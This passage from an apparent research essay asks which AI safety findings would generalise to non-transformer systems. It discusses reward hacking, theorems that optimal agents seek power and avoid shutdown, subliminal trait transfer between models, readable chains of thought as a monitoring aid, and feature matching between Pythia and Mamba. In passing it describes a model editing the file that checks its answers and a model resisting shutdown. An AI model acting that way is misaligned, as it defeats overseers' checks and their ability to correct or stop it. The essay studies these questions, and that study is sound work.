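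A hackable proxy may also never lead to hacking. The definition counts policies that score badly on the proxy but do great good, even if an agent is unlikely to find them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing agent, which is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore starts from a proxy that tracks the true reward under some ordinary reference policy, and examines whether optimisation breaks the correlation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formally defines such a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is closer to what worries developers, but whether a proxy counts as hackable now depends on how good the reference policy was.

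The claim that optimising an imperfect proxy can do harm rests on little beyond mathematics and a system with a wide range of possible behaviour. The claim that it will do harm also requires training to find the harmful policies, which depends on learning and selection. Neither claim depends on attention mechanisms or training on human text. Of the five findings considered here, this one has the strongest case for being general, though the amount of harm will depend on the proxy.

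### Power-seeking

Money and freedom of movement help with most goals, so several writers have inferred that a capable AI would seek power almost regardless of its goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into theorems about optimal policies, which are policies that collect at least as much reward as any other.

They define the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

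POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent had no control over it. E is the average over reward functions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The fraction at the front puts the result on the scale of a single reward. If rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

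A simplified case shows how the theorems work. An agent at a fork can go left to one final state, or right to a choice of two. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three final states, and four of them put the highest reward on the right. An agent that maximizes only the reward of its final state should therefore go right in two thirds of cases.

By "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues mean most of the functions you get by taking any one reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. Their result requires the larger set of outcomes to contain a copy of the smaller one, so that each shuffle that favours the smaller set can be paired with one that favours the larger.

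Shutdown is the most important case for safety. Being off is typically a single final state, while an agent that stays on can still reach many others. Turner and colleagues prove that in such environments, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown if the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Their example is Pac-Man with its usual rules but an arbitrary reward function, where running into the ghost leads to one "game over" screen and staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes.

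These results are not true by definition. The paper includes a small environment where one action leads to the state with more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. For the rest, going to that state would be a detour.

Turner and colleagues cite critics such as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who suspect that worries about power-hungry AI come from treating machines like people. The theorems answer that objection because they don't assume human-like drives. It is much less clear that trained systems meet the theorems' conditions, and Turner and colleagues describe several of the difficulties themselves.

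Learned policies are rarely optimal, even when they are better than any human's. An appendix to the paper describes a state with 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ available actions, two of which lead to places the agent could not otherwise reach. In theory the state gives the agent a lot of power, but no realistic learner would find those two actions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the comparison of power to policies that fall short of optimal by a bounded amount. This covers agents that plan slightly badly, but helps little with systems that hardly plan.

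The theorems also assume that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, which is seldom true outside games. A more serious problem is that counting the shuffled rewards gives every arrangement equal weight, whereas developers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues accept this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

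Training uses reward to adjust a network's parameters, but the resulting network does not necessarily aim to maximise reward, or anything else. To apply the theorems to it, we would have to know what its goals are and how consistently it pursues them.

Whether a trained system would resist shutdown therefore depends mainly on where its goals come from. At present they come from its data and its developers' choices, so the claim that it would resist belongs in the lower half of the table. The claim would move up to the third row if someone showed that strong training of any kind tends to produce long-term goals that nobody has screened for shutdown resistance. The theorems can't show this because they take the goals as given.

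### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to that trait, an effect they named subliminal learning. A "teacher" model that favoured owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out everything except the numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and it came to favour owls too. The effect appeared when the teacher and student had started as the same model, but not when their starting weights were unrelated.

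Cloud and colleagues explained this with a theorem, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate as a guarantee about the student's first step. Let both networks start with parameters θ₀, and let further training move the teacher by Δ. For small changes, the teacher's outputs z then shift by:

z(θ₀ + Δ) − z(θ₀) ≈ JΔ

J is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The student now takes one step towards matching the teacher's outputs. By the usual rule for such steps, it moves in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. To see whether this takes it towards the teacher, multiply the step by Δ:

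Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's change has any effect on the outputs the student copies. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, even when it trains on inputs unrelated to what the teacher learned. If the teacher's change made the teacher better at a task, a small enough step will, to a first approximation, improve the student at that task too.

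A small image classifier makes this easier to study. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated a test devised by Cloud and colleagues. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs, but the spare outputs also change because they depend on the same inner layers.

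The student starts with the teacher's original weights and learns to match the three spare outputs on images of random noise, without seeing any digits or labels. It then scores an average of 55% on real digits over 100 runs, where guessing would give 10%. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), which calls the spare outputs "ghost outputs", traces, in the same set-up, how an update computed on a noise image changes the network's prediction for a digit.

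The theorem covers only one step, but the student takes many, so Kitkana and Arora compared each update with the one that would have improved digit recognition. The two updates pointed slightly in the same direction on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from every update, digit recognition accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the mechanism in the theorem causes the effect in this network.

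The derivation works for any network that training can adjust smoothly. Zhang and Chen found the same effect in simulated quantum networks, whose calculations run on the states of quantum bits. But the theorem applies only when the teacher and student start with the same weights, and therefore share an architecture. It doesn't cover a student that starts with different weights, even if both models are transformers trained on the same text. Under the theorem's explanation, subliminal learning depends on a shared inheritance, as the genetic code does, so it belongs with accidents of design and descent.

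Architecture can also affect how much of the teacher's change the student picks up. In another of Zhang and Chen's experiments, the teacher learned to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, and the student copied only its outputs for handwritten digits. A quantum network passed on 95% of the confusion, and a small, fully connected classical network passed on 41%. Convolutional networks, which detect local patterns in an image, passed on almost none. This is consistent with the theorem, because the teacher's change may barely affect the outputs that the student copies.

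### Induction heads

If a text mentions "Mrs Abernathy" once, "Abernathy" will probably follow the next "Mrs" too. Transformers often predict such repeats with an induction head, a part of an attention layer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that came after it. The induction head usually depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token before it. The induction head can then search for the position marked "Mrs" and copy the name there.

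"Capable language models have induction heads" is a claim about a component of transformers, so it rests on an accident of design. A more general claim is that good sequence predictors copy from context. This rests on principles of learning and on data in which things recur, because training to predict any repetitive sequence will reward a network for using the repetition, whether the sequence is computer code, music, machine logs or human prose. Mariscal describes his method as generalizing in the same way, from claims like "robin's eggs must be blue" to claims like "eggs must be spheroid".

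Memory size also limits copying. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to about 15.6 bits, so a network whose entire memory of the text is a one-million-bit state can reproduce at most about 64,000 random tokens exactly. Attention avoids this limit because its record grows with the text. State-space models have a fixed-size state, so we should expect them to copy in some form, but by a different mechanism and less accurately over long stretches. A safety method based on finding induction heads would need changes even if the model still copied.

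### Readable chains of thought

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can read this chain of thought for signs of a harmful plan. The argument for relying on it starts from a limit on computation that applies to any system with a fixed number of layers. Such a system can do only a limited amount of calculation in one pass, so harder problems require it to store partial results and use them in later passes.

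The limit doesn't determine where a model stores its intermediate results. Today's models write many of them as text because developers designed them that way, and the text is in English or Chinese because of the training data. Overseers also need the text to reflect the calculation that produced the answer, and further training could change whether it does, even if the architecture stays the same. A company could move the reasoning into the model's internal activity next year if that were cheaper. Readable reasoning therefore belongs in the last row, among present circumstances, although the need for intermediate steps is general.

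### When the general explanation is not the cause

Sorting findings depends on explaining them correctly, in AI as in biology. The owl experiment is a useful test because researchers have examined its causes closely. If Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains it, transfer should depend almost entirely on shared starting weights. Research from 2026 suggests the explanation is more complicated.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect in two open language models to a steering vector, a single direction in the residual stream that shifts behaviour when added to a model's activity. Instructing the teacher to love an animal moves its activity along such a direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers gives it a similar vector. When they removed the direction from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, nearly all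 the transfer disappeared. This mechanism is compatible with a match between teacher and student, but it is more specific than the theorem requires. They also found no transfer with plain gradient descent, the simplest training rule, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that failure.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even more local cause. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer resources by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

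The effect also depended on the wording around the numbers. The model Qwen normally receives a default instruction that begins by telling it that it is Qwen. A student trained with that instruction named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50% of answers, up from 9% before training, but in only 13% when the test omitted the instruction. Switching off the trained addition only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for the animals tested this way. With no instruction, the effect depended on the chat-format markers instead and disappeared without them. On this evidence, the owl result rests on a fine-tuning method and a chat format, both of which are incidental design choices.

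That conclusion was too narrow as well. In October, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reported transfer in a small model when all its weights were trained by plain gradient descent, with no chat format. Plain gradient descent needed a much higher learning rate, which may be why Blank and colleagues saw no transfer. Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data and size.

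Transfer through numbers was usually much weaker when the student and teacher started as different models. Among students that beat every comparison model trained on neutral numbers, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points when the student started as the same model as its teacher, and 0.8 points when the starting weights and the order of training data were different. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after long training that had damaged the student's general ability with language.

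Models that had started out the same no longer had a consistent advantage when the student was trained in another way, by writing ordinary text and learning from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each next token. The pairs that Tang and colleagues describe as having different architectures were Pythia and OLMo, which are both transformers, so the result doesn't show whether a trait would pass from a transformer to a state-space model.

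One experiment suggests how a trait can spread without shared weights. Researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often each number appeared. When teacher and student had started as the same model, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A frequency bias is an ordinary statistical signal, and models with different weights might pick it up if they associate numbers with animals in similar ways.

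"Subliminal learning" may therefore be one name for several effects. The theorem holds, and it accounts well for the image classifier. For language models, it gives one sufficient condition for transfer, though many readers reasonably took it at the time to be a necessary one. Classifying the owl result by the theorem would have made the effect look narrower than it is in one respect, because traits can pass between models with unrelated weights, and broader in another, because in some chat models the effect disappears when a few words of the prompt change.

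The other findings could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a language model cheats on a programming test by editing the file that checks its answers. The theorem on proxies could explain this in general terms, but the model has also read many accounts of people cheating on tests and may be imitating them. A model that tries to avoid shutdown may be pursuing a goal that it couldn't achieve if it were shut down, or it may be continuing a familiar kind of story about robots. The behaviour would look the same either way, but only the explanations that don't involve imitation give us a reason to expect it from an AI that had never read human writing.

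## How much evidence do one example, or several related ones, provide?

Even when we are unsure why a finding holds, we can ask how much the cases seen so far should raise our confidence that it holds elsewhere. Astrobiologists have studied this question most carefully for the origin of life. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, and many scientists took this as a sign that life begins easily. In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis calculated that the chance of life arising on a planet like Earth was probably above 13%. Brewer replied in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) that the early start is some evidence that life is common, but that life may still have begun only once in the history of the universe.

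### Life's early start on Earth

The answer depends heavily on prior assumptions, as Spiegel and Turner showed in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011). They treat the origin of life on a suitable young planet as a random event with a constant average rate of λ per billion years, so the chance that life has begun after t billion years is 1 − e^(−λt).

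Life's early start on Earth may be weaker evidence for a high λ (the rate at which life arises) than it seems. Evolution on Earth took nearly four billion years to produce anyone who could ask how readily life begins. If it always takes about that long, a planet of Earth's age has observers only if life began there early. Those observers will all find an early start on their own planet, even if life hardly ever begins. This is an observer selection effect, because our existence limits what we could have observed.

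Spiegel and Turner therefore compare Earth only with planets where life began soon enough to produce observers by now. Let Δt₁ be the longest that life can have taken to begin on Earth, given the evidence, and Δt₂ the longest it could have taken and still left time for us. The probability of the early start is:

P(early start | λ) = (1 − e^(−λΔt₁)) / (1 − e^(−λΔt₂))

This is close to 1 if λ is very large. If λ is tiny, it is close to Δt₁/Δt₂, because a single rare event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window. The evidence can therefore favour fast origins over slow ones by a factor of at most Δt₂/Δt₁. That factor is 15 with optimistic dates (0.2 and 3 billion years), but only 1.1 with cautious ones (0.8 and 0.9 billion years), which is almost no evidence.

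A factor of 15 has little effect on someone who starts out nearly certain. Spiegel and Turner tried three priors, or ways of spreading belief over the possible values of λ before looking at the evidence. A prior uniform in λ, from 0 to 1,000, makes small rates very improbable, and one uniform in 1/λ makes large rates very improbable. Life's early start changed almost nothing under either prior, and Spiegel and Turner found that Lineweaver and Davis had in effect used a prior uniform in λ without stating it. Spiegel and Turner preferred to give each order of magnitude the same weight. With rates from 0.001 to 1,000 and the optimistic dates, the probability that λ is below 1 fell from 50% to 12%. It stays higher if the prior also allows rates so low that life begins once per galaxy.

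In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) added the time that intelligence takes to evolve as a second unknown. He compared two extremes, life that typically starts much faster than it did on Earth and life that typically starts much more slowly. When the first evidence of life is early enough, the odds in favour of the fast extreme are at least T/(2t), where T is how long Earth stays habitable for creatures like us (about 5.3 billion years) and t is the time before that first evidence. Disputed carbon traces from 4.1 billion years ago give odds of 8.7 to 1. The oldest undisputed microfossils are too late for this formula, but a longer version gives odds of 2.8 to 1. Kipping also found odds of about 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again.

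A later study dated the last universal common ancestor to 4.2 billion years ago, which cuts t to 0.2. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) reports that this raises the odds to 13 to 1, above the 10 to 1 that statisticians conventionally call strong evidence. Kipping adds that the new date may turn out to be wrong, and that planets like the early Earth could be rare.

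Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, still conclude that life's early start on Earth does not rule out life being very rare. This is compatible with Kipping's result, because the 13 to 1 odds only multiply the odds a person began with. Someone who thought slow origins were 1,000 times more likely than fast ones should now think they are about 77 times more likely.

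A second origin of life would be far better evidence. Our own planet had to be inhabited for us to observe it, as Spiegel and Turner point out, but its neighbours did not. Suppose life had half a billion years to begin on Mars. At a rate of 0.001 per billion years, the chance that it did is 0.0005, while at a very high rate it is close to 1. Finding life there would favour the high rate by a factor of 2,000, in addition to whatever we learn from Earth. Scientific American's *Life's Probability Problem* notes that even then we might not know how long life usually takes to emerge. The calculation also assumes that no microbes travelled between the two planets. If life on one came from the other, we would still have only one example.

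### What one case does to an estimate

These astronomers write about planets, but a simpler calculation of the same kind works for AI. Suppose researchers find that a transformer can hide a trained-in behaviour from standard tests. We want to estimate f, the fraction of equally capable AI designs that could do the same. A convenient family of priors for a fraction is Beta(a, b), which gives each value of f a weight proportional to f^(a−1)(1−f)^(b−1). After s cases with the trait and m cases without it, the estimated frequency is:

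(a + s) / (a + b + s + m)

The numbers a and b therefore act like imaginary cases seen in advance.

| Prior | What it assumes | No cases | One with the trait | Ten with it | One with it, one without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Every frequency is equally likely | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | Nearly all designs have it or nearly none do | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
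| Beta(1, 9) | The trait is probably rare | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

One positive case puts the estimate anywhere from 0.18 to 0.92, depending on the prior. Kipping prefers priors that favour the extremes, because the laws of nature are unlikely to be tuned so that about half of all planets succeed. A similar argument supports using Beta(0.1, 0.1) for AI. If a trait follows from how learning works, nearly all trained systems should have it, and if it follows from an accident of design, few others will. Under this prior, nine more positive cases would only raise the estimate from 0.92 to 0.99, while a single counterexample would lower it to 0.50. It therefore makes sense to look for the system most likely to lack the trait.

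The estimate can also be badly wrong even when the arithmetic is right. Brewer and colleagues imagine people whose only evidence about the sizes of countries is where they were born. With a flat prior, someone born in Monaco should assign a probability of 3/4 to Monaco having more people than the United States. Most people would do better with this method, because few people are born in Monaco. We don't know whether transformers make up a large share of possible AI designs or a tiny one.

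### How the first example came to be a transformer

People would have been around to ask about AI even if the first capable systems had used recurrence, or something nobody has tried, instead of attention. We therefore don't have to correct for the observer effect that concerned Spiegel and Turner, but its absence doesn't make the transformer a random draw from the possible designs.

Hardware is a large part of why transformers became dominant. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Graphics processors are fast at large, regular matrix multiplications, and both attention and feed-forward layers consist mostly of these. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a feedback loop that followed, in which cheap training attracted better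 tools and more investment, which made the next transformer even cheaper. According to *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), the original Mamba could not use the matrix-multiplication units on graphics processors, and the tools built around transformers are a major obstacle to newer designs. Commercial success also favored systems that customers could talk to.

This kind of selection distorts some findings more than others. For example, hardware that rewards parallel training favours designs that benefit from writing out intermediate results, so this behaviour may be more common among the systems we have than among those we could have built. The choice of hardware seems less likely to affect whether an imperfect proxy can be hacked.

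AI researchers can choose which ingredient to change when they build a new example, but in practice they build most new examples largely from parts of old ones.

### What the alternatives share with transformers

Brewer and colleagues imagine a Welsh woman, Alice, who tries to improve her estimate of the Welsh share of the population by adding a second person, Bob, to her sample. If she met Bob in Wales, he is probably Welsh too, so she learns much less from him than she would from a stranger picked at random. Mamba, RWKV (a recurrent language model), hybrids and diffusion models raise the same problem because their developers work in the same field and draw on the same resources.

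Most new language models inherit training data or initial weights from earlier ones, according to *PhyloLM* (2024), which reconstructs their family trees from the tokens they produce, much as biologists use gene variants. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructs the trees from the models' weights, which differ more between distant relatives. Outsiders need such methods because more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, come with no information about their descent.

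A model with a new architecture may still reuse weights from an existing model. The developers of Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, began with the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive transformer. RWKV's developers have converted Qwen models by replacing the attention layers with recurrent ones and keeping most of the rest.

| System | What differs from an ordinary transformer | What it typically shares with one |
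|---|---|---|
| Mamba or RWKV, trained from scratch | A fixed-size state replaces attention | Human text, next-token prediction, a residual stream, often the tokeniser |
| RWKV, converted from a transformer | The same | All of that, plus most of the trained weights |
| Hybrid, such as Kimi K3 | Recurrent layers replace some of the attention | Human text, next-token prediction, the remaining attention |
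| Diffusion model, trained from scratch | It fills in many positions at once | Human text, and often a transformer as its network |
| Diffusion model, started from an autoregressive one | The same | All of that, plus the trained weights |

Every system in the table learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Many also train on text that other models wrote, so traits can also spread from one model to another, as in subliminal learning.

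The best-known comparison across architectures, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), found that the features in a small Mamba matched those in Pythia, a transformer of similar size, nearly as well as the features of two Pythias trained from different random starts matched each other. The Mamba and the transformer had both learned from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and used the same tokeniser, residual connections and vectors of 768 numbers. Using the same data was sensible for an experiment about architecture, because it leaves fewer other explanations for any difference. But it also makes the Mamba a poor second example of AI in general, because the similarities between the two models may come from their shared data.

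### The mathematical link between state-space models and attention

Even Mamba and transformers differ less than they seem to. Dao and Gu showed that some state-space models and some forms of attention are two ways of doing the same calculation.

The argument is short. It starts from the state-space update, hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, and adds the step that reads an output from the state, yₜ = Cₜ·hₜ. Take one channel of the input, so that each xₜ is a single number, and let Aₜ simply multiply the whole state by a number aₜ between 0 and 1. Starting from an empty state, substitute each update into the next. The third output is:

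y₃ = (C₃·B₃)x₃ + a₃(C₃·B₂)x₂ + a₃a₂(C₃·B₁)x₁

In attention, each position has a query Q, a key K and a value v. The current position compares its query with the key at each position so far and uses the resulting scores to weight the values:

y₃ = (Q₃·K₃)v₃ + (Q₃·K₂)v₂ + (Q₃·K₁)v₁

The two expressions match if C is the query, B the key and x the value, except that the state-space model also multiplies older terms by the a's. In the plumber sentence, "keys" is seven words before "shelf". If every a were 0.9, the contribution of "keys" would shrink to 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, of its original size by "shelf". Because Mamba's updates depend on the input, the contributions of important words can shrink more slowly.

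The attention in this comparison omits the softmax, the step in ordinary transformers that turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Dao and Gu say in a footnote that the connection covers only certain kinds of attention, despite their title. Dao's blog post *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* explains that softmax attention falls outside it because writing it in the same form would take infinitely long keys and queries, and the matching state would be infinite too. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that approximations with a state of limited size generally cannot reproduce softmax attention exactly.

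*Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) credits Hu and colleagues with extending the result to models that, like the original Mamba, let different parts of the state fade at different rates. *Mamba-3* (2026) still builds on the attention-like form. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM update their state non-linearly and do not fit that form, so in this respect they are more distant from transformers than Mamba is.

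Dao and Gu looked for the link partly to reuse techniques developed for transformers, and their Mamba-2 has its own version of attention heads. So if Mamba-2 and a transformer both copy names from earlier in a text, they may do so because their layers perform related calculations. But the result concerns the form of a layer, and two layers of the same form can still learn quite different things.

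### How many examples do related models amount to?

Survey statisticians have a standard way to discount related cases. Suppose we average n measurements, each with variance σ², and any two have correlation r. The variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For independent measurements it would be σ² divided by their number, so the related ones are worth:

n(effective) = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Fourteen models with a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1 independent cases, and with a correlation of 0.5 they count as about 1.9. These correlations are illustrative, not measured. If the correlation is r, the effective number of cases never exceeds 1/r, so at 0.5 even a thousand models count as fewer than two independent ones. As a rough approximation, we can put the effective number of cases into the Beta formula. With a flat prior, ten positive results at a correlation of 0.9 then give an estimate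 of about 0.68, compared with 0.92 if the results were independent.

Researchers have measured correlations for a narrower question, whether language models make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to do so less than once. The difficulty of the items explains only part of the correlation. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, which preserves the effect of difficulty, the average correlation was only 0.06.

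Adding more models to a panel provides little extra evidence. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimates that a panel of 32 models is worth about two independent votes on similar tasks. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judges to check product descriptions, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Using models from different developers therefore adds some independence, but with a correlation of 0.34, a panel of any size is still worth fewer than three independent votes. Changing developer may not always help, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models estimate unfamiliar quantities and found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike than other pairs.

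None of these figures is the right r for an alignment finding, because they measure shared mistakes about sentences rather than a shared tendency to deceive. The right r also depends on the finding. If models pick up a trait from stories about people, then a Mamba, a hybrid and a diffusion model trained on the same web pages will probably all have it or all lack it, so together they provide little more evidence than one model. If a trait depends on attention, the Mamba is close to an independent test, but a diffusion model with a transformer inside it is not. We therefore can't count independent AI examples until we name the explanation we want to test.

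### Which systems come closest to a separate origin?

Among language models, the best candidates for independent evidence are those trained from scratch with more than one ingredient changed. A diffusion model trained from scratch has a different objective, and replacing its transformer with another network would change the architecture too. It would still learn from human writing, which is the ingredient most likely to explain human-like behaviour. Hybrids such as Kimi K3 are much more capable, but they are closely related to the transformer. Models converted from a trained transformer are the weakest candidates because they start with what it has already learned.

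Among systems that do something difficult, reinforcement-learning agents that never read text are the furthest from this family. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. But its origin is not fully separate, because it used gradient descent and residual connections, and people supplied the rules and the definition of winning. The self-copying programs in Tierra used neither text nor gradient descent, but they are too simple to tell us much about capable AI.

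## Do different architectures learn the same internal features?

A Mamba model trained on web text can help test whether a network without attention learns the same internal features as a transformer. Many safety methods depend on finding a particular feature inside a model, so the answer affects how much of that work would carry over to a different architecture. Such a model is not a good second example of AI in general, because it has too much in common with a transformer.

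The universality hypothesis is the idea that different neural networks learn the same things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Zoom In* as the last of three claims. The first was that networks consist of features, patterns of activity that stand for something understandable, such as a curve or a dog's head. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, small parts of a network that carry out a recognisable calculation. The third was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called all three speculative, and recalled the three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

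In four networks that classify images, Olah and colleagues found detectors for curves and for places where fine detail meets coarse detail. Similar detectors appeared in networks trained on a different collection of photographs. The researchers described this evidence as anecdotal. All four networks were also convolutional, so they were more alike in design than a transformer and a Mamba model are.

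Much research depends on whether the hypothesis is true. If it is, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for them in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and, as Olah and colleagues put it, "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues compared the second case to a world where each species' cells had entirely different parts, so studying cells in general would make little sense.

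They also warned against relying on correlation. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs, but they are different features. Good evidence would show that the same features form in many models and that the same pattern of weights connects them. No comparison of transformers with Mamba has fully met that standard yet.

### How researchers match features between two models

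Comparing neurons across architectures is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one that responded to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. According to an essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of interpretability research, superposition has made analogous structure much harder to find in language models than in image models. Mamba also has no close counterpart to the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers. When Wang and colleagues compared neurons in the two architectures anyway, they found almost no similarity.

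They used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from the residual stream, calculates how active each of its features is, and rebuilds the vector from the active ones:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … 

Here fᵢ is the activity of feature i. The parameters wᵢ and bᵢ determine what activates it, and dᵢ is the direction it contributes to the rebuilt vector x̂. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ but also penalises the total activity, so the autoencoder learns to represent each vector with a few of its very many features. The procedure doesn't depend on attention, so it works on any network that has a vector at each token.

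Wang and colleagues trained one autoencoder after each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M and one after each of the 24 layers of Mamba-130M. Each autoencoder turned vectors of 768 numbers into 24,576 possible features. They then ran both models on the same million tokens of web text and recorded the activity of every feature at every token. This gave each feature a list of a million numbers. For each Pythia feature, they searched all the Mamba features for the one with the most similar list:

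ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the list for the Pythia feature, vⱼ is the list for a Mamba feature, and corr is the Pearson correlation. The correlation is 1 if the two activities rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The comparison is simple because the models share a tokeniser, so entries at the same position in both lists refer to the same token.

A partner could come from any layer, and several Pythia features could have the same partner, so a high average score doesn't mean the two models' features match one to one.

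### What the comparison of Pythia and Mamba found

The average best correlation was 0.74. Interpreting that number requires knowing how well two transformers would match and how consistent the autoencoders are, so Wang and colleagues ran two further comparisons.

| What they compared | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One Pythia with itself | Only the training of the autoencoders | 0.81 |
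| Two Pythias | Also the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | Also the architecture | 0.74 |

The first row compares a model with itself, so a perfectly reliable method would score 1. Retraining the autoencoders alone lowers the score by 0.19. Retraining the transformer lowers it by another 0.05, and replacing it with a Mamba lowers it by only 0.02 more. This breakdown is rough because correlations aren't additive. But without the two extra comparisons, one could easily have attributed the whole gap between 0.74 and 1 to the difference between attention and a fixed-size state.

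The same subtraction works for individual features. For 90% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba scored between 0.22 lower and 0.14 higher than the best match in the second Pythia. For more than 60%, the difference was close to zero.

This is good evidence that changing the architecture had a small effect on the features the autoencoders could find. It is weaker evidence about the models as a whole, since autoencoders recover only some of a network's features and may merge several into one, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also favoured Mamba slightly. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible matches in Mamba, compared with about 295,000 in the second Pythia. Many of the extra candidates are probably near-copies from neighbouring layers, but having more candidates still tends to raise the best score.

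Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV-169M, another model trained on the Pile. They found similar but slightly lower scores, perhaps because of how the autoencoders were trained, and do not conclude that RWKV is less like a transformer than Mamba is.

Matched features also tended to be at about the same relative depth. For example, the best match for a feature in the fourth of Pythia's 12 layers was usually near the eighth of Mamba's 24. The early layers fit this pattern less well when the search started from Mamba, whose first five layers mostly matched Pythia's first two. Simple features seem to take up a larger share of Mamba's depth than of Pythia's.

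### Simple features match best

Simple features matched much more closely than complex ones, which the averages don't show. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and these were mostly very simple, responding to a single token such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Most features that scored below about 0.2 had no pattern that a person could identify.

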